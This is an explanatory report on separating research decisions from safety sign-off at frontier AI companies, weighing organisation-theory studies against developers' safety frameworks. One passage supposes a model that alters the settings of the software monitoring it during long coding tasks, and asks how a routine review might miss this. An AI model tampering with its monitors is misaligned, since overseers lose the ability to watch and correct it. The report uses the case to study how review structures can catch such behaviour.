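# Separating research decisions from safety approval in frontier AI companies

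## What it means to separate research decisions from safety approval

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. People at these companies make research decisions about a model, such as which training method to try, how large a model to build and what to improve next. They also decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to customers. A safety sign-off is a recorded decision that a model or activity is safe enough to go ahead.

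Structural separation means placing research decisions and safety approval in units with different staff, managers, incentives and decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, block or reverse a choice, rather than only advise on it. The opposite arrangement is embedding, in which safety staff work inside the research teams whose work they assess. Supporters of separation argue that people who have spent a year building a model are badly placed to judge whether to hold it back. Opponents reply that reviewers outside the research team know less and slow everyone down.

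### One model, from experiment to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of stages that overlap and often repeat. A safety sign-off could come at any stage, and it would approve something different at each one.

The work starts with exploratory research, where nobody knows the result in advance, such as trying a new training method or a new architecture (the basic design of the network). Research leaders decide which ideas get staff and computing time, and which results to build into the next large model. A safety sign-off at this stage would approve a risky experiment or the adoption of its result. Anthropic has a version of the second kind. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it assesses them for safety and "monitorability" (roughly, how well people can keep watch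 on what a model does), as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model acquires broad knowledge by processing billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The research decisions are how large to make the model, what data to use and when to start. A safety sign-off would cover whether the run may start and, at intervals, whether it may continue. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing most of the safety work before the run begins. Developers can forecast dangerous abilities using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. They can then prepare protections without the pressure of a release deadline.

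Anthropic made a safety decision at this point in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (getting an AI system to behave in line with human values and intentions). The delay will run longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the terms used here, Anthropic withheld sign-off and made it conditional on satisfactory progress.

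Developers then train the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and coding an automatic check can do it. Researchers choose the tasks and the rewards. A sign-off would cover those choices and then the altered model, whose abilities may have moved well beyond what earlier tests measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Developers also alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so there is no natural point for a review and the company has to choose one.

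Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. The research decision is what to use the model for. The company might, for example, have it design, train or improve future models, a use that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out as potentially concerning. Safety approval would settle who may use the model, for which tasks, with access to which systems, and for how long without a person checking. It could also cover details such as what proportion of the changes to the company's training software a human expert reviews, which is one of the questions for developers in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

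A company can approve a model for one internal use but not another. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before its staff use it for research on making future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use, Mathur reported. Regulators require little disclosure about internal use and attach most obligations to external release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Internal approval therefore depends largely on the company's own policy.

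Public release comes last. Engineers combine the model with an interface, content filters and other software. The company decides when to launch, for which customers, and whether to run the model on servers it controls or publish its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) for anyone to download. The sign-off covers both the launch and its protections. A company can refuse to approve a release even if its own staff already use the model every day. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same November announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

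### What a sign-off rests on

At every stage the reviewer considers similar information about the model's capabilities and safeguards. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Good testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can. Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as security against theft of the weights, filters on what users ask and receive, and limits on access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

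A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

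Frameworks turn part of the sign-off into a rule. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, triggers a requirement for the company to maintain a specified level of security, to keep the risk of major economic damage below 1% a year. Someone still has to choose the 60%, decide whether the testers tried hard enough, and judge whether the security is as good as the engineers believe. In a template framework that METR (2025) drafted for developers, the step after risk analysis is headed "risk acceptance determination", and separation concerns who makes that determination.

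### Five questions to ask about the reviewer

Engineers who check critical software use the word "independent" more strictly than most people do. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) explains that the IEEE, a professional body that writes engineering standards, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Academies describe independence as a checking team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. For a safety reviewer at an AI company, independence comes down to five questions.

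Separating research decisions from safety approval depends partly on who employs and promotes the reviewer, and on whom the reviewer reports to. If the head of research writes the reviewer's appraisal, the reviewer risks a worse appraisal with every refusal. The head of research can also withhold a bad finding that nobody else receives, so findings need to go directly to the board to prevent this.

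A safety reviewer may have the power to block work, or may only give an opinion while someone else decides. The power to block is much stronger if work needs the reviewer's approval to proceed than if it proceeds unless someone objects in time. Its strength also depends on who can overrule a refusal and whether they must do so on the record. If the chief executive can quietly set a refusal aside, the reviewer is in effect only an adviser.

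Separation depends partly on what information the reviewer receives and who controls the reviewer's budget. A reviewer with the raw results, the model itself and time to run new tests can check more than one who has only the research team's summary. The National Academies observed that managers facing tight deadlines and budgets can feel pressure to cut independent checking, even when large software changes and the serious consequences of error call for more of it.

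The answers place an arrangement on a scale. The table gives a typical case of each kind.

| Arrangement | Employed and promoted by | Reports to | Power | Information | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The research team's manager | Head of research | Persuades colleagues | Sees the work daily | Part of the research budget |
| Advisory group | The company, outside the research team | A senior executive | Recommends; the executive decides | What researchers submit, plus some tests of its own | Set by the executive |
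| Unit with a veto | Its own managers within the company | Chief executive or board | Blocks, unless a named person overrules it | Access to models and records by right | Set outside the research department |
| Outside body | Another organisation | Its own leadership | Whatever law or contract grants | Whatever law or contract grants | Public money, fees or its own funds |

Few real arrangements fit neatly into one row. Campos and colleagues want one set of senior managers to make risk decisions and different people to advise and challenge them, led by a chief risk officer who makes no risk decisions personally. That officer would be separate from the decision-makers but have no veto. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks companies to admit "embedded evaluators", who are outsiders with "employee-like access". They would be fully separate in employment but only slightly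 separate in information, and access alone would not let them block a decision. (Despite the name, this is not embedding in the sense used here, since they do not work for the research team.) OpenAI moved towards embedding in its reporting lines in July 2026, when it put one executive in charge of both research and safety teams, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

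A company can employ hundreds of safety specialists without separating research decisions from safety approval, if none of them can stop a launch. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). In that reply, OpenAI addressed whether the team existed and whom it reported to, but did not say whether anyone on it could stop a launch.

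A company might also separate safety research, which looks for ways to make models safer, from capability research, which looks for ways to make them more capable, but neither kind of research is an approval decision. Mathur reported that during its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. These transfers increase the amount of safety work but don't change who approves models. A company could also have safety and capability researchers share an office and a manager, and still send every finished model to a separate approver.

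### The case for separation in seven premises

The argument for giving safety sign-off to a separate unit with power to block runs through seven claims.

1. Research choices and safety approvals are different kinds of decision and need different structures. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations decide, distinguished "programmed" from "nonprogrammed" decisions. In plainer terms, a routine decision is a recurring choice that people can make by an established procedure, and an innovative decision is a new or ill-defined choice for which no procedure exists. The premise treats sign-offs as largely routine and research choices as largely innovative.

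2. Separate units do each job better than a mixed one. The organisation theorist James March called the search for new possibilities exploration and the refinement of what is already known exploitation. Ambidexterity is an organisation's ability to do both well at the same time. On this premise a company achieves it by dividing the work between units, and a single team that has to switch between the two does worse at one or both.

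3. A second approver catches harmful errors at a tolerable loss of good projects. Approving something that should have been rejected is an error of commission; rejecting something that should have been approved is an error of omission. If a project needs two approvals where it used to need one, the company should make fewer errors of commission and more errors of omission. The premise is that the exchange is worth it. It could be true even if research and approval were the same kind of decision, because a second look may help in either case.

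4. The approver can be independent in fact. A company can draw a separate box on its organisation chart and leave pay, budget and the last word with the people under review. The premise requires good answers to the five questions in practice, including when a refusal would be expensive.

5. A separate reviewer still knows enough to judge. Researchers learn a great deal about a model that never reaches a report: which tests looked odd, which results they could not reproduce. A reviewer in another unit has to get at this knowledge through records, access and conversation, or make up for its absence with independent testing.

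6. Little harm can happen before the sign-off. An approval at public release protects nobody from an accident during an experiment, a training run or internal use. Either those stages are fairly safe, or the company must move the sign-off earlier and repeat it, which gives the reviewer many more decisions to take.

7. The delay is affordable. Review takes time, and competitors may not wait. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. For the premise to hold, the protection must be worth the lost time, and the delay must not simply hand the lead to a developer that takes less care.

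## Whether routine and innovative decisions need different structures

The first premise in the case for separation rests on the claim that rules and a chain of command suit routine decisions, while innovative decisions need looser arrangements. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since the 1950s, and part of it holds up. The premise also depends on safety sign-offs being mostly routine. That describes many of them well, but it is least accurate when a model does something nobody expected.

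### Simon's two kinds of decision

Simon distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He gives reordering office supplies as an example of a programmed decision and Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings as an example of a nonprogrammed one. A decision may have no set procedure because the problem is new, because its structure is hard to make out, or because it matters so much that it deserves its own treatment. An important enough decision can therefore be nonprogrammed even if a company makes it every month.

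Simon treated routine and innovative decisions as the ends of a continuum, with most decisions somewhere in between. He said that people who have both routine and open-ended tasks tend to do the routine ones first, because those come with deadlines and a known method. He called this a "Gresham's law" of planning, after the maxim that bad money drives out good. To counter this, he proposed making particular people or units responsible for the open-ended work.

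At a frontier developer, this is a reason to keep researchers out of routine approvals. It applies equally within a safety team, whose members could spend every week approving minor updates and never investigate a strange result.

### Rules for stable work, loose structures for change

Burns and Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961) is the classic account of how a firm's structure should depend on its circumstances. They studied British firms, many of them trying to move into electronics after the Second World War, and described two extremes of management.

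In a "mechanistic" firm, managers break the work into specialised tasks and define each person's duties and methods precisely. Instructions travel down the hierarchy, and only the people at the top are supposed to understand how all the work fits together. In an "organic" firm, people keep redefining their jobs as they work with others. Information and advice travel sideways, and whoever knows most about a problem takes the lead.

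Burns and Stalker thought mechanistic management suited stable conditions because managers must know in advance what the duties are to write job definitions that fit together and leave no gaps. That requires a task that stays the same and rules that people have tested over a long time. The system then takes little effort to run. The boss settles questions the rules don't cover, such as how late an employee may arrive.

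In a fast-changing market, new problems keep coming up that are nobody's job, and the person at the top no longer knows enough to assign them. Organic management works better in these conditions because everyone is expected to take on whatever needs doing. It is also tiring, and many of the managers in these firms were anxious about what their colleagues expected of them and wanted clearer roles.

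The sociologist Gordon Marshall thought the book's main findings still seemed robust after more than 25 years of further research, but he found its causal argument hard to follow. The most important factor, the code of conduct that the chief executive imposed, appears only towards the end.

Burns and Stalker's work doesn't fully support Premise 1, because they matched whole firms to their markets and technology, whereas the premise is about matching structures to single decisions. They reported that firms often used both systems at once, and called the two "a polarity, not a dichotomy". So a company could run its approvals by rule and its research loosely. But they didn't measure whether firms that mixed the systems in this way did better.

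They also found a drawback to dividing work. In mechanistic firms, whenever a fault crossed a departmental boundary, people blamed whoever had handed it over. A design engineer told them about "tennis games played with the responsibility for anything that goes wrong" after designers passed their drawings to production. The same could happen between a research team and an approval office. Once researchers have submitted a model, they might treat its dangers as the office's problem, while the office assumes that the researchers have looked for anything its own tests would miss.

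Organic management also poses a problem for safety review, because people in an organic firm settle by consensus who has authority. That works when everyone wants the same thing, but a reviewer who has to refuse a launch against the wishes of the people who built the model can't depend on them to agree that the reviewer has that authority.

### What later studies measured

Later researchers turned these descriptions into scores for centralisation, the degree to which decisions rest with people at the top, and formalisation, the degree to which written rules govern the work. *Organizational Innovation* (1991), a meta-analysis by the management scholar Fariborz Damanpour, statistically combined the results of earlier studies on 13 possible influences on innovation. It found that more centralised organisations innovated less.

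That agrees with Burns and Stalker, but the underlying studies mostly counted how many innovations an organisation adopted, and rejecting a bad idea doesn't raise that count. Damanpour also tested whether the effects depended on the stage of the work, since some writers had argued that centralisation makes it harder to start an innovation but easier to carry it out. The stage changed the effects less than the type of organisation and the scope of the innovation did.

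*The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* (Keum and See, 2017) contrasts two influential individual studies that reached opposite results. Laura Cardinal (2001) studied 57 pharmaceutical companies and found that both centralisation and formalisation went with more radical innovations, meaning new drugs. Jansen and colleagues (2006) studied new products in banking and found that both went with worse results for radical innovations. Cardinal's study is the closer comparison for frontier AI, because drug development is also long, expensive research with dangerous failures.

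Keum and See suspected that such studies reached conflicting results because they did not separate generating ideas from choosing among them. They studied hierarchy of authority, the extent to which people need a superior's oversight and approval to do their work. They expected more hierarchy to hurt the generation of ideas but help the selection, and they tested this with an experiment and with sales records.

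#### The experiment

Keum and See ran the experiment online with 101 adults, who had worked for an average of 23 years and were each paid $1.50. Every participant was given the role of a junior manager in a team. For 47 of them, the team had a vice president who would monitor their progress and assess their output. The other 54 were in a team of equals, who would do the assessing. Participants listed ideas for protecting the environment, then picked the best five from a list that mixed their own ideas with 20 that supposedly came from co-workers.

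People with a vice president came up with an average of 6.7 ideas, compared with 7.8 for people among equals. The difference was statistically significant only after Keum and See adjusted for the time each person spent on the task. Independent raters found no significant difference in the quality of the ideas. When choosing ideas, people with a vice president picked ones that were slightly more original, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but no more feasible.

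The clearest result was that participants favoured their own ideas less when they had a vice president. Co-workers' ideas made up nearly three quarters of a typical list, but only 51% of the picks made by people among equals and 63% of those made by people with a vice president. Participants favoured their own ideas even after Keum and See controlled for how highly they had rated each idea. Having a vice president removed about 40% of this bias overall, and almost all of it from people's first choices.

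So people are bad at judging their own work against other people's, but they do better when they know a superior will look at the result. The experiment didn't test a separate approver, though, because in both groups the same person thought up the ideas and chose among them, and the vice president never made a decision.

#### The fashion company

Keum and See then obtained three years of sales records from a multinational fashion retailer for its 16 largest in-house brands, covering about 199,000 items. They measured success as the share of each production run that the company sold. To measure hierarchy, they asked 13 of the company's designers to rate the brands they knew on a five-point scale, using statements such as "I have to ask my boss before I do almost anything".

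The brands' products differ in how much inventing and choosing they require. For basic clothes, designers mostly repeat designs from the past two or three years, choosing one out of every three or four candidates. For trendy clothes, they have to invent designs six to eight months before the season. The brands also order some trendy clothes after the season has begun, when designers can see what is popular and mainly have to choose. In-season orders of basic clothes only replace stock that is running low.

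| Type of clothes | Main task | Predicted effect of more hierarchy | Change in share of stock sold, per extra point of hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, planned ahead | Choosing | Better | +3.1 percentage points |
| Trendy, planned ahead | Inventing | Worse | −0.9 percentage points |
| Trendy, ordered in season | Choosing | Better | +9.7 percentage points |
| Basic, ordered in season | Neither | None | −0.9 percentage points |

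Three of the four predictions held. For the fourth, Keum and See expected no effect but found a drop as large as the one they count as evidence that hierarchy harms invention, which weakens that evidence. The evidence that hierarchy helps with choosing is stronger. The effect is larger, appears in two categories, and was found again in leather accessories, which the company mostly picks from outside suppliers.

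The study also analyzed failures (designs that sold less than half their production run) and hits (designs that sold more than 85%) separately. For basic clothes planned ahead, each extra point of hierarchy was associated with about 37% lower odds of a failure. For trendy clothes planned ahead, it was associated with about 13% lower odds of a failure and about 33% lower odds of a hit, so bosses seem to have discouraged hits more than failures.

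These findings rest on less evidence than 199,000 items would suggest, because hierarchy varied only between brands, and the study covered just 16 brands in one company. Between 5 and 12 designers rated each brand, on only two statements because the executive who approved the research insisted on a shorter survey. Hierarchy was not randomly assigned, so the more hierarchical brands may have differed in other ways too. Keum and See also used one-tailed tests throughout, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant.

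Keum and See also review two studies of situations closer to outside review. Yuan and Zhou (2008) found that people who expected an external evaluation produced fewer ideas but did more to improve the ones they had. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013) found that units within an organisation undervalue ideas from other units. A separate safety team might therefore correct for researchers' attachment to their own model but have its own bias against work from outside the team.

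#### Game start-ups

*The myth of the flat start‐up* (Lee, 2022) found a similar trade-off in a large sample of video game start-ups. Companies with fewer layers of management had more creative success, defined by novelty, but less commercial success. In Lee's explanation, too few managers had to direct too many people, and employees drifted into power struggles and aimless exploration.

Hierarchy came with only a small loss of creativity in a comparison of studios responsible for more than 190,000 games. Each extra layer of management was associated with customer ratings about 1% lower and global sales 14% higher, according to a book excerpt in Fast Company Middle East, *Why it's dangerous to have a company without hierarchy*. Customer ratings are a rough measure of novelty, and studios whose games sell well can afford more managers, so higher sales could partly explain the extra layers.

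These results are evidence against leaving exploratory research with no structure at all. Lee explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure* that successful companies that start out flat usually add managers at about 20 or 30 employees. Someone also has to drop weak ideas tactfully, because employees get attached to them. Google's founders once removed their engineering managers and had a few hundred people report to a single vice president. Within months, some projects were duplicates and others lacked resources, and the founders ended the experiment, according to Fast Company Middle East's excerpt.

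The right amount of hierarchy also seems to depend on what makes the work difficult. In data on video game teams from 1995 to 2007, Stevanovic's *Environmental Context and Team Structure* (2021) found more hierarchy and specialisation where the environment was complex, but less where it was unpredictable. These findings describe how teams organised themselves, and their choices may or may not have been wise. Even if they were, frontier AI research is both complex and unpredictable, so the findings would support both more hierarchy and less.

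The best structure also depends on a firm's size. In a computer model by Jaeho Choi and Saerom Lee, the best number of employees per manager falls as a firm grows, because the firm is short of ideas at first and later lacks the time to deal with them. The paper is under review at a journal and is summarised on the Wharton School's *Saerom (Ronnie) Lee* page. A large AI company probably has more proposals than its managers can examine properly, so choosing well among them would be more valuable than having one more idea.

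### Two sign-offs, one routine and one not

Whether a safety sign-off is routine depends on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "High" threshold for each dangerous capability it tracks, at the level where a model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If a model fell below that threshold, a distilled version of it, which is a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate the original, ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly.

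Other updates may need testing, but the testing can be routine too. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset cut-off scores and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. If every score is below its cut-off, the group may recommend no further action.

When a model's scores are far below the cut-offs, the decision is very close to what Simon meant by a programmed decision. People have chosen the tests, the cut-offs and the consequences before the model arrives, so a junior employee or software could apply them. Such rules are fast, and a research leader who wants to launch will find it hard to argue with a cut-off set months earlier. However, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A score just under the cut-off therefore calls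 for more thought than one far below it.

Now suppose a tester working on something else notices that a new model, given long programming tasks, sometimes changes the settings of the software that monitors it. No one has written a test for this, and the model's scores on the existing tests are all low.

The closest entry in OpenAI's framework is "Undermining Safeguards". OpenAI lists it as a research category, which means it is still studying the area and has set no formal thresholds. OpenAI suggests making sure the safeguards can withstand the behaviour, but only if the model has already reached a High or Critical level (Critical is the more dangerous) in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This model hasn't, so an office that only compared scores with cut-offs would approve it.

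OpenAI couldn't quickly turn the behaviour into a formal threshold either, because one of its five conditions for fully tracking a capability is that it can be measured, and so far the only evidence is a few odd transcripts. The reviewers would have to find out whether the model does this in only one set-up or in many, invent a test, decide how much evidence is enough, and probably ask the people who trained the model which behaviour they had rewarded. Nobody can predict what they will find or how long it will take, so this sign-off is at least as innovative as the research under review.

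A rule-bound approval office would be badly placed to investigate an odd transcript. As Burns and Stalker point out, telling people exactly what their job is also tells them what they don't need to do. Staff hired to run a fixed set of tests quickly may lack both the skills and the time to investigate, and they will have a queue of ordinary updates to approve, each with a launch date.

OpenAI has made some provision for such cases. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using test results and "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts, laboratory studies or people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reasons that frequent releases need automated tests, and that slower investigations should check from time to time whether those tests still work, which is a sensible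 way to combine routine and innovative decisions.

The weak point of having separate structures for routine and innovative decisions is that somebody has to realise a case isn't routine, and a high test score won't alert them to a behaviour that no test covers. The advisory group decides whether the framework applies to a model in ambiguous cases, but someone has to bring it the case first. The people most likely to notice something odd are those who work with the model every day, and most of them are in research.

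Research also involves routine decisions that a company can handle by rule, such as restarting a training run after a hardware failure or sharing out computing time among small experiments. The safety department, in turn, makes a novel and consequential decision when it chooses the cut-off scores. Since both departments make both kinds of decision, Simon's distinction gives no reason to draw the organisational boundary between them.

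### How far this carries over to catastrophic risk

Fashion and game companies can usually recover from a failed product. A failed design leaves a fashion company with unsold shirts, and the company knows within a season which designs failed. Thousands of failures a year let researchers estimate how a little more hierarchy changes the odds of failure. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a company can't make up for one with several successful launches. Even if hierarchy strongly affects ordinary failures, we still wouldn't know whether a reviewer would catch the rare model that could do enormous damage.

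The task is different too. The designers in Keum and See's study were choosing the most promising of several options, and they knew a good deal about each. A safety reviewer usually has to work out whether a single model has a dangerous fault that may not show up in testing. The company has already paid for that model and wants to use it.

The larger difficulty is that senior managers at an AI company may want a launch more than anyone else does. In fashion and games, senior managers wanted good sales and the studies measured sales, so it is unsurprising that closer supervision improved them. At an AI company, supervision by senior managers could stop a researcher from favouring one model over another and still push everyone towards releasing whichever model was chosen. Hierarchy can make a sign-off safer only if the reviewer's superiors care about safety when it conflicts with their other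 goals, and none of these studies tested that.

The bias towards one's own work is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies, because it concerns how people judge and has little to do with clothes. Keum and See connect it to many experiments in which people gave too much weight to their own first opinion and too little to other people's advice. Researchers who have spent a year on a model have far more invested in it than someone paid $1.50 to type a few ideas has in those ideas. They also know far more about it, so a reviewer without that knowledge could be less biased and still make a worse decision. Nobody has measured how large the bias is at AI companies.

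Premise 1 holds only in part. Choosing well takes more oversight than inventing does, and the people who built a model shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it is safe. But safety approval is routine only for small updates with low scores, not when something unexpected comes up. A company can give someone outside the research team the power to refuse approval, and let that person work as researchers do, with time to investigate and no fixed list of tests. This may not require much bureaucracy. Keum and See couldn't tell whether the benefits of hierarchy come from having many layers or from having any at all. If a single layer is enough, one well-informed approver might provide most of the protection.

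## Separate units or mixed ones: the research on exploration and exploitation

Premise 2 is that a company might do research and safety approval better in separate units, even though each involves both routine work and unfamiliar problems. The premise comes from studies of established companies that tried to run a profitable business while developing its replacement. On balance, those studies favour separate units with strong links between them, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the best-known numbers. None of the studies looked at a unit whose job includes stopping another unit's work.

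### Why organisations drift towards what already works

Most of this research starts from an argument in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation brings benefits soon and fairly reliably, and the people who did the work can see them. The benefits of exploration come late or never, and often go to another department. A company that learns from its results will therefore do more exploitation, get better at it, and benefit from it even more. Each step is sensible, but the company can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial.

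March used a computer simulation to study one part of this problem, how people in an organisation learn from each other. The simulated world contains 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some blank. The organisation also has a "code", the official view in its rules and procedures, which starts blank. Nobody can check a fact directly. The organisation can tell who is better informed overall, but not which of their beliefs are correct.

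In each period, wherever the code contradicts a person's belief, that person adopts the code's version with probability p₁. The code can also change to match people whose beliefs are more accurate overall. If, among them, those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code changes on that fact with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. When p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, that probability is 87.5%.

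Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the code is right. Organisations ended up knowing more when people adopted the code slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Organisations did best when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly. Suppose a newcomer is right about something and the code is wrong, and p₁ is the chance in each period that the newcomer adopts the code's belief. If p₁ is 0.9, the chance that the newcomer still disagrees after two periods is 1%. If p₁ is 0.1, it is 81% after two periods and 35% after ten.

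Staff turnover had a similar effect. New recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but where people adopted the code quickly, a moderate number of recruits improved it because their beliefs were different. Turnover mattered even more when the facts kept changing. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell until it was no better than guessing.

March also found that slow learners contributed most of the improvement while fast learners got most of the benefit. People therefore have little reason to hold out against the prevailing view, so an organisation that wants some of them to hold out has to arrange for that.

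An organisation can put exploration in a separate unit, but March's model has no units. A 2010 simulation by Fang, Lee and Schilling came closer to modelling them by dividing an organisation into groups and varying the number of links between them. Partly isolated groups learned best, because isolation kept different ideas alive for longer and the links let good ones spread.

This is a reason not to seat safety reviewers permanently among the researchers whose work they judge, because they would soon pick up the team's beliefs about its AI model. But the organisation in the theoretical model knows who is better informed, while the head of research and the safety reviewer at an AI company may disagree about which of them is.

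### Switching, separating or mixing

Researchers have proposed three main ways for a company to explore and exploit. Robert Duncan suggested in 1976 that companies use dual structures, with a loose one for coming up with an innovation and a stricter one for carrying it out. Tushman and O'Reilly argued in 1996 that companies have to pursue small improvements and radical changes at the same time. They proposed placing the two in separate units, with senior managers responsible for both.

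Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002), in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, preferred to let individuals divide their own time, an approach known as contextual ambidexterity. A salesperson, for example, would decide whether to spend the afternoon on an existing customer or on a new one with slightly different needs. Managers would set ambitious goals, hold people to them, and give them enough support and trust to use their judgement.

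Gibson and Birkinshaw acknowledged problems with separating exploration from exploitation and with mixing them. Separate units duplicate work and become isolated from each other, and morale falls in the unit that the company runs to generate cash. People who do both jobs have unclear roles, and their existing work tends to crowd out new work. Gibson and Birkinshaw still expected mixing to be more sustainable, because it helps the whole organisation adapt, not just the unit in charge of new business.

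Under Duncan's approach, one team at a frontier developer might experiment freely and then follow strict procedures before a launch. Under Tushman and O'Reilly's approach, a safety unit and a research unit would have different staff but report to the same senior managers. Under Gibson and Birkinshaw's approach, each researcher would decide how much of the week to spend looking for dangers.

### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

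The most striking evidence for separate units comes from *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004). O'Reilly, Tushman and three colleagues examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as successful if the product did well commercially or the company applied what it had learned.

| Structure | Position of the project | Attempts | Successful |
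|---|---|---|---|
| Functional design | Inside the existing departments | 7 | A quarter |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the company but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | Outside both the company's organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous organisation | A separate unit under the existing senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |

That is at least 14 successes out of 15 for the ambidextrous design and about 2 out of 20 for the other designs combined. The existing business also held steady or improved in almost every ambidextrous case, but often declined under the others.

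A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the structure may not have caused it. Managers chose the structures, and they are more likely to give a project its own unit and a place in the senior hierarchy if they already believe in it. The projects in the table's third row lacked senior support by definition, so the comparison may mainly show that projects do better when powerful people back them. The researchers also chose the companies because they had attempted both kinds of innovation, and judged success themselves.

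Some projects changed structure partway through, which allows a fairer comparison of the same project before and after. Eight moved to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. However, companies tend to reorganise projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. They also tend to change several things at once.

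*USA Today*, for example, set up its online news service in 1995 on a different floor, with outside recruits and its own way of working. The service grew slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor, shared little with it and kept most of the available money. Starting in 1999, the paper's president, Tom Curley, replaced the head of the online service, gave executives a common bonus and dismissed 40% of his executive team. The heads of the newspaper, online and television units also began meeting every day to share stories. The online service later became profitable enough to help the company through the collapse of internet stocks.

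The online staff were in a separate unit both before and after these changes. The unit's connection to the newspaper changed, as did the leadership, the pay and the people at the top. So the case is evidence that isolation can deprive a unit of the resources it needs, but it doesn't show whether the online service would have done better inside the newsroom.

O'Reilly and Tushman also report that projects inside the ordinary departments did as well as those in separate units when the new product was meant to replace an existing one directly. This exception matters for AI because a frontier developer's new model usually replaces its last one.

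In *Organizational designs and innovation streams*, Tushman, Smith and colleagues (2010) followed 13 business units and 22 innovations over time and again favoured ambidextrous designs. The study is not an independent check, because it is by the same five researchers.

### Surveys of larger numbers of companies

The main evidence for contextual ambidexterity has a different weakness. Gibson and Birkinshaw surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational firms. They asked whether each unit's management systems worked towards the same goals (alignment) and whether those systems let the unit respond quickly to change (adaptability). They then compared the answers with ratings of the unit's performance.

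Five units scored high on both adaptability and alignment, and their performance averaged 4.60 on a seven-point scale. The 18 units with middling scores on both averaged 4.10. Units that were mainly adaptable averaged 3.74, and those that were mainly aligned averaged 3.21.

The same senior and middle managers had supplied all of these ratings. A manager who feels good about a unit may rate everything about it highly, which would produce a correlation even if alignment and adaptability had no effect on performance. Gibson and Birkinshaw therefore repeated the analysis using junior employees' ratings of alignment and adaptability and managers' ratings of performance. The highest group's lead over the middling group shrank from 0.50 points to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant. The mainly aligned units still scored lowest, but most of them belonged to a single company.

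The performance ratings partly measured satisfaction, including whether people thought their organisation was achieving its full potential. They correlated well with financial results (0.75), but this was checked only across the ten parent firms.

Even a perfect version of this survey would not show that mixing works better than separating, because it measured whether units managed to do both things and did not compare units that divided the work with units that left it to individuals. One of the five best units, the North American operation of an oil and gas company, gave its staff considerable freedom but kept a few matters, including risk assessment, under tight central control.

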